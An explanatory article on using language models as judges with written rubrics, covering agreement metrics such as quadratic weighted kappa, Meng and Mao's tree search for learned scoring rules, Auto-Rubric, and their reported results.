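# Written Criteria for Language-Model Judges: When They Improve Judgments on Complex Tasks, Where They Fail, and What They Cost

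## How language models are used as judges, and what written criteria add

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to score a text or choose the better of two. Researchers use them to compare chatbots, grade student essays, rate summaries and supply the reward signal for training other models. Human raters are slower and much more expensive. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, are cheap, but they count the words a text shares with a reference answer and so miss most of what makes an open-ended answer good.

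Many judges receive written criteria along with the text. A criterion is a single standard, such as "the essay supports its claims with evidence". A rubric is a set of criteria, often with a description of what earns each score.

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole procedure as one line:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the text being judged, C is the context around it (mostly the prompt), ⊕ is the designer's chosen way of joining the two, and P is the language model that generates the evaluation E, which can be a number, a choice, a label or a sentence. A rubric in the prompt is part of C. Adding one gives the model more text to read before it answers but leaves the model itself unchanged.

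Language-model judging takes two main forms, single-text and pairwise. In single-text judging, the judge might receive a news article and one summary of it, be asked to rate the summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and return a 4. In pairwise judging, it receives the article and two summaries, is asked to pick the better one, and returns "Summary 1". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between the two forms. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, so six chatbots make 15 pairs per question and sixty make 1,770. Single scores avoid that growth, but they can miss small differences between two answers, and they may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise verdicts can also depend on the order of the answers. GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases when two deliberately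 similar answers were swapped. The usual remedy is to run the judge in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice.

### One essay, three prompts

Suppose a student has written a letter to a newspaper about whether computers are good for people, and the school marks on a scale from 1 to 6. The shortest usable prompt is a bare request:

> Read the letter below and give it a score from 1 to 6. Reply with the number only.

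A second version tells the judge to reason first:

> Read the letter below. Describe its strengths and weaknesses, then give it a score from 1 to 6.

The last one supplies a rubric:

> Read the letter below. Score it on each criterion, then give an overall score from 1 to 6.
>
> Evidence. 5–6: specific, relevant support for each main claim. 3–4: some relevant support, thinly developed. 1–2: little or irrelevant support.
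>
> Organization. 5–6: each paragraph follows from the one before. 3–4: a visible plan with abrupt jumps. 1–2: no order a reader could follow.

With the bare request, the model has to supply both the standard and the verdict. When asked to reason first, it still sets the standard, but it can draw on its written analysis when it scores, which often helps. In *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, Chiang and Lee (2023) found that ChatGPT's ratings were consistently closer to human ratings when it was asked to explain them. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt, in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and in 3 when it was shown a reference solution that it had produced separately.

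The rubric version sets the standard, though it doesn't indicate what overall score a well-evidenced but disorganized letter should get.

### Where rubrics come from

Rubrics come from educational measurement. *Using rubrics online*, a University of Missouri System guide for teaching staff, gives Goodrich's 1996 definition, in which a rubric lists what counts in a piece of work and describes levels of quality for each item, from excellent to poor. The guide distinguishes rubrics from checklists, which need only a yes or no per item. It says teachers typically use rubrics for tasks and performances, not for questions with one agreed correct answer.

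LLM researchers borrowed the word "rubric" and use it more loosely. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs, and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, as the letter-grading prompt above does. An atomic rubric, which a schoolteacher would call a checklist, reduces every criterion to a statement that the judge can only mark true or false.

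Written criteria were adopted quickly in LLM evaluation. Early work mostly treated quality as a single thing, and MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues released in 2023, relied on one overall verdict from GPT-4. In the same year, *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a definition of one criterion at a time (coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance for summaries), had it write evaluation steps from that definition, and then asked for a score. According to Chen and colleagues, rubrics also came into use in training through 2023 and 2024, because developers wanted a reward signal for open-ended tasks where no program can verify the answer. The lists of criteria have since grown longer. *Beyond Score Prediction*, a 2026 study of essay feedback, has GPT-5.5 check each piece of feedback against 166 rubric items.

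### Checking a judge against people

Researchers test a judge by running it on texts that people have already scored or compared, then measuring how well its verdicts match the human verdicts. A judge can do well on one measure of agreement and badly on another.

*Accuracy on pairs* is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the text that people preferred. Random guessing gives 50%. The measure also works for judges that score each text separately. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) counts a judgment as correct when the preferred response gets the higher score. The preferences in its benchmarks come from humans or from GPT-4, and in the GPT-4 cases, high accuracy shows agreement with an older model rather than with people.

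A judge's rate of agreement with people is easier to interpret alongside how often people agree with each other. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the votes that were not ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. A judge can exceed the human figure because individual raters sometimes differ from the majority, and GPT-4 tended to side with the majority. Agreement also depends on which chatbots are compared. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference in quality between the chatbots grew, so a judge can score well merely because its test pairs are easy.

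*Mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average distance between the judge's score and the human score. An MAE of 1 on a five-star scale means the judge is off by one star on average. Mean squared error squares each distance first, so one large miss counts more than several small ones that add up to the same distance.

*Rank correlation* measures how closely the judge's ordering of the texts matches people's, ignoring the size of the scores. Spearman's ρ is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of text pairs that the judge orders as people do, minus the share it orders the other way. Both run from −1 to 1. Ties can distort τ. When GPT-4 gave summaries whole-number scores, many of them tied, and Liu and colleagues measured a τ of 0.446. Finer, probability-weighted scores lowered τ to 0.418 but raised ρ from 0.502 to 0.514. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher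 τ to the ties, not to better judging.

*Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) is the customary measure in essay scoring. It was the only one in the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a competition whose essays many later studies reuse. It builds on Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. The quadratic version gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale with n levels, a pair of scores i and j earns the weight 1 − ((i − j)/(n − 1))², so that identical scores earn 1 and scores at opposite ends earn 0. Putting those weights into the formula and simplifying gives a version that is easier to work by hand:

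κ = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average squared distance between the two raters' scores for the same text. Dₑ is the average squared distance over all pairs of one score from each rater, whether or not the scores are for the same text.

Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena give a small example in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*. A human gives three essays the scores 1, 2 and 3, and the judge gives them 2, 1 and 3. The squared distances are 1, 1 and 0, so their mean, Dₒ, is 2/3. Pairing every human score with every judge score gives nine squared distances that add up to 12, so their mean, Dₑ, is 12/9 = 4/3. Kappa is 1 − (2/3)/(4/3) = 0.50.

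Two more imaginary judges, marking the same three essays, bring out how the measures differ.

| Judge's scores (human: 1, 2, 3) | Pairs in the right order | MAE | Spearman's ρ | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0 of 3 | 0.67 | undefined | 0 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The judge that gives every essay a 2 has the same mean absolute error (MAE) as the judge that swaps the scores of two essays, even though its scores don't distinguish between essays. Kappa reveals this difference. The judge that scores every essay one point too high has the worst MAE but ranks the essays perfectly.

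By a common convention, an automated essay scorer needs a QWK of at least 0.70 against human scores. But kappa depends on the scale, which makes that threshold less reliable than it seems. Changing the 3s in the worked example to 4s raises kappa from 0.50 to 0.79, even though the agreements and disagreements stay exactly the same. With real essays from one ASAP assignment, Doewes and colleagues trained a scoring model that fell below the threshold, at 0.675, when they averaged the two human raters' marks, and passed it, at 0.702, when they added them. *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, by Albatarni and Elsayed, also shows that the measure can be unstable or misleading, depending on the dataset's size and the balance and range of its scores. It is safest to compare kappas only within one dataset and one scale.

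Two further measures come from search engines and suit tasks such as recommending scientific papers. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how consistently a ranked list places relevant items above irrelevant ones, averaged over queries. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) adds up the relevance of the items in the list, giving more weight to those near the top, and divides the total by the total for the best possible order.

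### What a rubric adds, and on which tasks

In early tests, written criteria helped a little. Liu and colleagues used SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. They first gave GPT-4 a prompt that only named each dimension and asked for a score from 1 to 5, and its scores had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.479 with the human ratings. Adding a task description and a written definition of the criterion raised the correlation to 0.500, and adding evaluation steps written by the model itself raised it to 0.514.

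Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, made nearly the same comparison as the one above between a bare request and a rubric prompt, using 12,100 essays by learners of English. Four small or mid-sized models from 2024 scored every essay with no rubric, with a 78-word rubric and with the full 375-word rubric from the dataset's original scoring. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B agreed more closely with the experts when given either rubric than when given none. The full rubric improved agreement over the short one by less than 0.01 QWK at best, which is surprising because the experts had used the full rubric themselves. Gemini 1.5 Flash got worse as the rubric got longer, because its scores rose. Agreement between the models and the experts was around 0.6, compared with a typical 0.8 to 0.9 between experts. Yoshida expected that reasoning models,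 which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, might behave differently, so the result is a poor guide to current judges.

One possible reason for such small gains is that a capable model already has a usable standard. The scores GPT-4 gave to single answers matched its pairwise choices so well that Zheng and colleagues inferred that it had a fairly stable internal rubric. Meng and Mao (2025), in *Learned-Rule-Augmented Large Language Model Evaluators*, had a much smaller model, Qwen-7B, propose its own principles and grade essays by them. Across 600 responses, however, the principles varied widely, and the scores were inconsistent even when the principles matched. A written rubric would help a model like that more.

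Meng and Mao's remedy was to learn rubrics from graded examples. They report that the method helps most on tasks that require complex analysis and offers limited improvement on tasks that need little reasoning. This claim most needs testing, and it rests on four datasets (essays, paper recommendations, product reviews and summaries) that differ in length and subject as well as in difficulty. They also caution that the method may fail where raters do not follow one set of rules and a diversity of assessments matters more, but they did not test this, since all four datasets give a single target score for each text.

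The claim's two key terms, "complex reasoning" and "subjective", are also too broad to test as they stand. "Complex reasoning" covers both weighing many aspects of a long essay, where no single aspect settles the score, and checking a mathematical solution, where one wrong step does. A list of criteria is directly relevant to the weighing, but a judge that cannot tell whether the solution is right may gain more from a reference answer. "Subjective" is even broader, because raters can disagree for different reasons. They may share a standard but apply it carelessly, in which case a clearer rubric could make them more consistent. They may accept the same criteria but rank them differently, in which case they lack a trade-off rule, which states how to decide when one criterion favours one text and another favours the other. Or they may hold different but defensible standards, in which case a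 rubric that brings the judge closer to one rater takes it further from another.

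## Learning scoring rules from graded examples by tree search

Meng and Mao found that Qwen-7B's own grading principles varied, and concluded that differing standards were the main reason its scores differed from human scores. To find a better standard, they use a search program that tests rubrics on human-graded texts and keeps those that bring a language model's scores closest to the human scores. They use prompting and training to address the separate problem of getting a judge to apply the rubric faithfully.

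The search produces a scoring rule made up of sub-rules, each of which pairs one aspect of quality with a guideline for assigning scores. In one of the learned essay rules, the guideline for organization assigns 5–6 to an essay with a logical structure and smooth transitions, 3–4 to one with a basic structure and uneven transitions, and 1–2 to one with no clear structure.

Meng and Mao write the goal as

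R* = arg min_R E[ L( p_M(y | s; R), p_H(y | s) ) ]

Here y is a text, s a score and R a rule. The distribution p_H(y | s) is the distribution of texts that human graders give score s, p_M is the corresponding distribution for the model under the rule, and L measures the gap between the two. The best rule, R*, minimizes the average gap. In practice, the search has a model score the texts and measures how well those scores agree with the human ones, without estimating either distribution.

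### How the search builds a rule

Before the search starts, DeepSeek-V2.5, a 236-billion-parameter model, writes a pool of candidate sub-rules. The prompt calls for aspects that are objectively measurable and as independent of each other as possible, each with a guideline of at most 60 words. For essays, the pool has ten aspects, and a rule can use up to six.

The search begins with an empty rule. At each step, it either adds a sub-rule from the pool or has the model rewrite an existing sub-rule's guideline to be stricter or more lenient. Every rule it reaches is a *state* in a tree. For example, {organization} is a child of the empty rule, and {organization, evidence} is a child of {organization}.

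The reward for each new state is its agreement with the human scores on 200 graded texts. Agreement is measured by QWK for essays, mAP for paper recommendations, Spearman's ρ for summaries and mean squared error for product reviews (presumably with the sign reversed, since a smaller error is better).

Having the model score all 200 texts under every complete rule would be expensive, so Meng and Mao simplify in two ways. The model scores each text under one sub-rule at a time, and the predicted score is the plain mean of the results:

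ŷ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k) / k

where p_j is the score under sub-rule j. The program also stores every p_j. If an essay already has a 4 for evidence and a 3 for organization, and the search adds word choice, the model only needs to score word choice. A 5 there makes the predicted score 4.

Meng and Mao use Monte Carlo tree search to choose which rules to try. *GLIDE* (2026), a paper on evaluating LLM agents, describes the method as a cycle of four phases, repeated until the computing budget runs out. The program selects a promising branch, expands it with a new state, estimates that state's value, and passes the result back up the tree. When language models use the method for reasoning, each step down the tree usually adds a token or a reasoning step, so the tree becomes enormous. In Meng and Mao's tree, each step adds or rewrites a whole sub-rule, and the value estimate is the reward on the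 200 texts.

For the selection phase they use a standard formula, Upper Confidence Bound applied to Trees (UCT):

UCT_i = W_i / N_i + C √(2 ln N_p / N_i)

W_i is branch i's total reward so far, N_i is its number of visits, and N_p is its parent's number of visits. The first term is the branch's average reward. The second term is large for branches with few visits, and the constant C sets its weight.

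Suppose a search for an essay-scoring rule has run ten trials, and the empty rule has three branches. The reward is QWK, and all the numbers are invented.

| Branch | Visits | Total reward | Average | UCT, C = 0.5 | UCT, C = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 6 | 1.80 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Organization | 3 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Word choice | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.27 | 0.24 |

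For word choice at C = 0.5, the UCT is 0.20 + 0.5 × √(2 ln 10 / 1) = 0.20 + 0.5 × 2.15 = 1.27. The program follows the branch with the highest UCT, so it picks word choice despite its poor average, because an average from a single trial is unreliable. At C = 0.02, it would pick the evidence branch, which has the highest average.

If C is 0.5, the program goes to {word choice} and adds sentence fluency. The model scores the 200 essays for sentence fluency, the program averages those scores with the stored ones for word choice, and the combined rule reaches a QWK of 0.34. Backpropagation adds this reward to the total of every state on the path back to the root. Word choice now has two visits, a total of 0.54 and an average of 0.27. Its UCT falls to 1.04, which is still the highest of the three, so the next trial goes down the same branch.

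Meng and Mao run the search in two stages. At first, the program can only add sub-rules, and a high C makes it sample many combinations. Once some rule in the tree reaches a preset size, the program switches to rewriting guidelines and lowers C, which concentrates the trials on rules that already work. At the end, it discards rules that rarely came up and keeps the five with the highest average reward.

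The first stage has few rules to search, since ten aspects, taken up to six at a time, make only 847 possible essay rules before any rewriting. Once the model has scored the 200 essays under each of the ten sub-rules, a program could compute the reward of all 847 from the stored scores without calling the model again. Tree search is more useful in the second stage, where each rewritten guideline needs new scores.

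### What equal weights and stored scores assume

Stored scores are valid only if an essay's score for evidence stays the same whichever other sub-rules are in the rule. Scoring each sub-rule separately guarantees this. It can also reduce the *halo effect*, in which a general impression of an essay spills over into the scores for its separate aspects. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 LLM judges on student essays and measured this effect as the correlation left between a judge's sub-scores after a statistical model had accounted for the essay's quality and the judge's harshness. When six of the cheaper judges scored each of the five aspects in its own call instead of all together, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

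When one prompt contains several criteria, their order also affects the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that a criterion's position in the list significantly shifted its scores in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, including all 24 on SummEval, one of the four datasets Meng and Mao used. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses a separate call for each criterion in its main experiments, partly to avoid halo effects.

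The search therefore tests rules under better conditions than those in which the judge later works. Meng and Mao put the learned rule in the judge's prompt, which they call Chain-of-Rule prompting. The judge reads all the sub-rules at once, scores each one and then gives an overall score, so halo and order effects can return. The judge also decides how to combine the sub-scores, so a rule whose reward was based on their plain average may behave differently.

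Using the plain average requires a stronger assumption, that every aspect matters equally. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this can fail with yes-or-no criteria. Asked for the capital of France, one response correctly answers Paris, and another names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, the wrong response scores higher because of its style. Yang and colleagues instead have a model compare the criteria two at a time, judging which matters more for the request, and compute weights from all the comparisons. On RubricBench, a set of paired responses with rubrics, this raised accuracy from 77.1% to 79.5%. Gains across six such benchmarks ranged from 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, though Yang and colleagues chose two of the method's settings separately for each benchmark, which may overstate the gains. Equal weighting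 therefore reduced accuracy on these chat tasks, but only modestly. Simply asking a model to assign the weights did not reliably help, as accuracy rose on four benchmarks and fell on two.

Criteria also differ in how reliably a model can judge them. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that tone or helpfulness is harder to judge than format or length. A plain average gives an unreliable score for tone the same weight as a reliable score for length.

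Another difficulty is that Meng and Mao require the aspects to be independent, but in essays they are correlated. In *Graph-Based Multi-Trait Essay Scoring*, Li and Ng (2025) found correlations of at least 0.6 between human scores for every pair of aspects in the ASAP essays, and 0.87 between word choice and sentence fluency. Some correlation is unavoidable, since good writers tend to be good at most aspects of writing. Still, a rule that includes both word choice and sentence fluency, as the learned essay rules can, counts much the same quality twice.

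### The rules it found

The table lists the aspects that appear in the five best rules for each task. The letters show which versions of the guideline those rules used: o for the original wording, s for stricter and l for more lenient.

| Task | Aspects allowed in a rule | Reward | Aspects in the best rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays (ASAP) | up to 6 of 10 | QWK | organization (o), word choice (o, l), ideas and content (l), sentence fluency (o), evidence and support (o, l, s) |
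| Paper recommendations (Relish) | up to 4 of 8 | mAP | applications (o, l), findings (l), goal (l), domain (o), idea (o) |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | up to 3 of 7 | mean squared error | positive sentiment (o, s), satisfaction (o, l) |
| Summaries (SummEval) | up to 4 of 4 | Spearman's ρ | coherence (o, l), consistency (o, l), fluency (o), relevance (l, s) |

These rules are easy to read, and most of them make sense. For paper recommendations, the rule on applications gives 2 points if two papers have the same or closely aligned applications, 1 if the applications are somewhat related and 0 if they are unrelated. No rule covers the papers' methods. The dataset covers biomedical research, and Meng and Mao suggest, plausibly, that researchers in that field care more about findings and applications than about methods.

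The review rule contains much less information. It gives the top sentiment score to overwhelmingly positive reviews and the top satisfaction score to reviewers who are completely satisfied and would recommend the product. Both guidelines more or less restate what five stars mean, so they may give a judge little new information.

For summaries, only the wording of the guidelines was left for the search to find. Meng and Mao supplied the only four aspects in the pool, and a rule could include all of them. The human score that the search tried to match was the plain average of people's scores on those same four aspects, so equal weighting was exactly right.

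The table has lenient guidelines for 10 of the 16 aspects and stricter ones for only 3. The model may have graded too harshly under the original wording. On the two ASAP assignments that Meng and Mao used, all 11 of the judges that Sunkavalli tested scored below the human raters, by 4% to 42% of the score range, while two trained humans differed from each other by less than 1%. QWK and mean squared error both penalize a judge that is consistently too harsh, so a lenient rewrite can raise the reward without changing what the rule values. But harsh grading can't fully explain the pattern, because six of the ten lenient aspects come from paper recommendations and summaries, where the reward depends on the order of the texts, and lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change that order.

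A mistake in the prompts may also have contributed. As printed in Meng and Mao, the prompt for stricter rewrites includes the instruction that the same text should receive a *higher* score under the new guideline, which belongs in the prompt for lenient rewrites. If the search used that wording, some of its "stricter" guidelines may not have been stricter.

Any correction the rewrites make for harshness is for the harshness of DeepSeek-V2.5, and another judge may need a different correction or none. Meng and Mao warn that learned rules may fit less well when one model finds them and another applies them.

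### Did the search rediscover human criteria?

For essays, Meng and Mao compared the learned rules with a human list of six aspects: ideas and content, organization, word choice, sentence fluency, conventions (such as spelling and grammar), and evidence and support. The best rules used five aspects, all of them on the human list. Only conventions was missing. Picking five aspects at random from the pool of ten would produce three matches on average, and the probability of getting all five right is

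C(6,5) × C(4,0) / C(10,5) = 6/252 ≈ 0.024

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. By the usual 5% threshold, the match is statistically significant.

However, Meng and Mao specified all six human aspects when they generated the candidates, and let the model propose others. The model added four: originality and creativity, audience awareness, clarity and coherence, and engagement and impact. The test therefore shows that the search chose the supplied aspects over the model's additions more often than chance would predict, but it gives no evidence that the search would have found the human criteria on its own. The search may have preferred the supplied aspects simply because engagement and originality are harder for a model to score consistently.

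The significance also depends on which aspects count as part of the human list. Meng and Mao cite the scoring guidelines that Mathias and Bhattacharyya (2018), in *ASAP++*, released with separate human scores for aspects of the ASAP essays. For these two assignments, Li and Ng list only five such aspects besides the overall score, and evidence and support is not one of them. If evidence and support counts as one of the model's additions, the search matched four aspects out of five, and the probability of doing at least that well by chance is (25 + 1)/252, or about 0.10. Evidence and support could reasonably count as human instead, since the official content aspect already covers how well a writer develops the main ideas, which includes evidence. But because the result depends on how this one aspect is classified, it is weak support for a general claim that the learned rules agree with human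 ones.

The missing aspect, conventions, would probably add little to a rule that already includes sentence fluency, because human scores for the two correlate at 0.89.

The search can only choose from its pool of candidates, so the pool's stability also matters. Meng and Mao generated the candidates 15 times, with the model set to give more varied output than usual, and compared the lists by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of different items across both. Most comparisons gave 0.3 to 0.4, which they describe as high. Two ten-item lists that share five items score 0.33, so about half of such a list would change from one run to the next. Meng and Mao say that differently worded aspects often mean the same thing, in which case the measure would understate the similarity.

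### Why uniform rules count as success

Meng and Mao also tried a different reward. Their standard reward is a single figure for the whole set of graded texts. The alternative looks at two texts at a time. It gives 1 point if the model puts them in the same order as people did and takes away 1 if not. For each text it then adds

1 − 2|s − s*| / range

where s is the model's score and s* the human score. A perfect score adds 1, a miss by half the scale adds nothing, and a miss by the full scale subtracts 1.

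They measured how much the ten best rules from each version varied. Entropy is low when the same few sub-rules recur and high when the rules draw on many different ones. It was 2.960 with the standard reward and 3.791 with the pairwise one, equivalent to about 8 and 14 equally common sub-rules if the figures are in bits. The average Jaccard similarity between rules was 0.467 with the standard reward and 0.127 with the pairwise one. Two rules with five sub-rules each would score 0.43 if they shared three and 0.11 if they shared one.

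Meng and Mao think this result favors the standard reward, because they were looking for a clear and uniform set of rules. But they don't report which set of rules led to more accurate judging, and uniform rules aren't necessarily better. Pairwise rewards may produce scattered rules because the rewards are noisy, since many different rules can look best by luck when there are only two essays to go on. The scatter could also reflect real variety in what graders value, and entropy and Jaccard similarity can't distinguish this from noise.

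Suppose half the teachers in a school care most about originality and the other half about correct grammar, and the dataset keeps only the average of their marks. The search will give a higher reward to a compromise between the two views than to a rule that captures either one, because the compromise fits the averages better, even if no teacher grades that way. The method uses one target score per text and one reward for the whole dataset, so it assumes that all competent raters would apply the same standard. The evaluation makes the same assumption by counting uniform rules as a success. This assumption may be close to true for essays marked to an official guide.

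### Auto-Rubric: criteria without a tree

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler way to extract criteria from human judgments. The method, Auto-Rubric, uses no tree search or training. It starts with pairs of chatbot responses in which one is marked as better. For each pair, a language model drafts a rubric that explains the preference, then judges the pair by that rubric. If it picks the wrong response, it revises the rubric and tries again, up to ten times.

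The rubrics picked the response people preferred for 86.1% of pairs at the start and 95.8% after nine rounds. When GPT-4 supplied the preferences, the figures were 93.9% and 99.2%. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4 being more consistent than people. These percentages measure how well each rubric fits the pair it came from, so they don't show how well the rubrics work on new pairs.

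The resulting pile of rubrics contains many near-duplicates, so the method then selects a small and varied subset. An embedding model turns each rubric into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program looks for the set R with the highest *coding rate*:

C(E, ε) = ½ log det( I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|) )

E is the matrix of the vectors, I is the identity matrix, |R| is the number of rubrics in the set, and ε is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set at 0.5. The coding rate measures roughly how much space the vectors span. With vectors of length 1 and natural logarithms, a single rubric has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves the rate unchanged, while adding a rubric with an unrelated meaning (a vector at right angles) raises it to 1.10. At each step, the program adds the rubric that increases the coding rate most, and it stops when there are no more gains.

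That happened after just 70 pairs, with about 60 rubrics selected. A final step groups them under five headings, such as factual accuracy and clarity, each with specific checks. On RewardBench2, a set of test questions with better and worse responses, selecting rubrics by coding rate led to 82.3% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for random selection. *HypoEval* (2026) also uses few labels, and reports closer agreement with people than G-EVAL after learning from only 30 human evaluations.

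Auto-Rubric checks each rubric against a single preference, whereas Meng and Mao's search tests whole rules against all the graded texts. That makes Auto-Rubric simpler, but it selects rubrics only by their meaning, not by how well they predict preferences when a judge uses them together. It also seeks variety within a single list, which is then used for every rater. Xie and colleagues note that the initial pool of rubrics usually contains conflicting criteria as well as overlapping ones. If two criteria from people with opposite tastes are both selected, the judge receives both, with no instruction about which should take priority.

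## Applying learned rules in the prompt and through training

Meng and Mao test two ways to make a judge apply learned scoring rules. One is Chain-of-Rule prompting, which leaves the model unchanged. The other is a rule-augmented evaluator (RuAE), a judge they train by reinforcement learning with learned sub-rules in its prompt. They report that Chain-of-Rule prompting helps most on tasks where judging takes complex analysis, and that RuAE, a 7-billion-parameter model, beats much larger reasoning models on such tasks. Their results support the claim about RuAE better than the claim about prompting.

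### Chain-of-Rule prompting

Chain-of-Rule prompting picks one of the search's five best rules at random and adds it to the task instruction and the text. For an essay, a shortened version of the prompt might read:

> Evaluate the essay below by these criteria.
>
> Word choice. 5–6: precise, vivid language. 3–4: adequate but generic. 1–2: inappropriate or confusing.
>
> Evidence and support. 5–6: sufficient, relevant evidence. 3–4: some relevant evidence. 1–2: little evidence, loosely related.
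>
> For each criterion, briefly analyse the essay and give a score. Then give an overall score from 1 to 6.

If the program randomly draws a new rule for each text, it can judge two essays from the same class by different criteria. Always using the single best rule would avoid this, but Meng and Mao don't compare the two methods.

Meng and Mao compare Chain-of-Rule prompting with two other prompts. The plain prompt asks for a score without guidance. The other, which they call chain-of-thought scoring, asks the model to write its own criteria before it scores. For every task except product reviews, this prompt also names the aspects they gave the search at the start. The comparison with self-written criteria is the better test of learning because both judges have criteria, but only the Chain-of-Rule criteria are fitted to human scores.

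### The four datasets

| Dataset | What the judge reads | Who set the target score | Scale | Training / test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | a student's argumentative essay | human essay raters | 1–6 | 2,382 / 1,200 |
| Relish | two biomedical papers | usually an author of one of them | 0–2 | 2,398 / 1,200 |
| Amazon | a product review | the reviewer | 1–5 | 1,812 / 1,200 |
| SummEval | a news article and a machine-written summary | three experts | 1–5, averaged over four aspects | 800 / 800 |

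The essays come from two of the eight ASAP assignments and average about 350 words. Reviews are much shorter. *The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus* (Keung, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes a separate collection in which English reviews average 179 characters, or roughly 30 words.

Brown, Tan and colleagues (2019) recruited more than 1,500 scientists to build Relish, described in *Large expert-curated database for benchmarking document similarity detection in biomedical literature search*. Each scientist started from one paper and labelled 60 candidate papers as relevant, somewhat relevant or irrelevant. A candidate was relevant if it would be interesting to read further or if the starting paper could have cited it. For 91% of the starting papers, one of the paper's own authors did the labelling. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that relevance is subjective, although *Benchmarking MeSH-augmented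 embeddings for biomedical document similarity* describes agreement between Relish annotators as high.

For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had three experts rate 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. At first the experts agreed poorly, at 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They then reviewed the scores that differed by more than two points, with each other's ratings visible, and agreement rose to 0.71. Coherence and relevance remained the most disputed. Those two probably account for most of the differences in the target score, because most systems averaged above 4.6 out of 5 on both consistency and fluency.

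### What the prompts achieved

The table shows Meng and Mao's results for the three prompts and for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. Higher is better in every column except reviews, which shows the average error in stars.

| Model and prompt | Essays, QWK | Essays, τ | Papers, mAP | Papers, nDCG | Reviews, MAE | Summaries, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V2.5 (236B)** | | | | | | |
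| Plain | 0.086 | 0.124 | 0.231 | 0.770 | 1.182 | 0.009 |
| Own criteria | 0.055 | 0.174 | 0.256 | 0.791 | 0.312 | 0.493 |
| Chain-of-Rule | 0.298 | 0.323 | 0.320 | 0.826 | 0.209 | 0.586 |
| **Qwen2.5-32B** | | | | | | |
| Plain | 0.131 | 0.235 | 0.294 | 0.818 | 1.212 | 0.546 |
| Own criteria | 0.071 | 0.223 | 0.287 | 0.829 | 1.119 | 0.569 |
| Chain-of-Rule | 0.163 | 0.258 | 0.319 | 0.849 | 1.123 | 0.600 |
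| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | | | |
| Plain | 0.286 | 0.298 | 0.291 | 0.821 | 1.21 | 0.401 |
| Own criteria | 0.122 | 0.231 | 0.293 | 0.824 | 1.18 | 0.398 |
| Chain-of-Rule | 0.316 | 0.325 | 0.293 | 0.826 | 1.20 | 0.456 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 0.315 | 0.279 | 0.210 | 0.799 | 0.222 | 0.521 |
| QwQ (32B) | 0.106 | 0.207 | 0.285 | 0.806 | 0.215 | 0.190 |

Learned rules did better than the plain prompt in all 18 comparisons, though several margins were tiny. They also usually beat criteria the model wrote itself. On essays, models of all three sizes had a lower kappa when they wrote their own criteria than when they were given no guidance.

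Learned rules improved essay scoring most for the largest model, DeepSeek-V2.5, although Meng and Mao write that the rules' advantage on essays grows as the model gets smaller. Compared with the plain prompt, the rules added 0.212 to DeepSeek-V2.5's kappa, 0.032 to the 32B model's and 0.030 to the 7B model's. Compared with self-written criteria, the gains were 0.243, 0.092 and 0.194, so the 7B model did gain more than the 32B model in that comparison.

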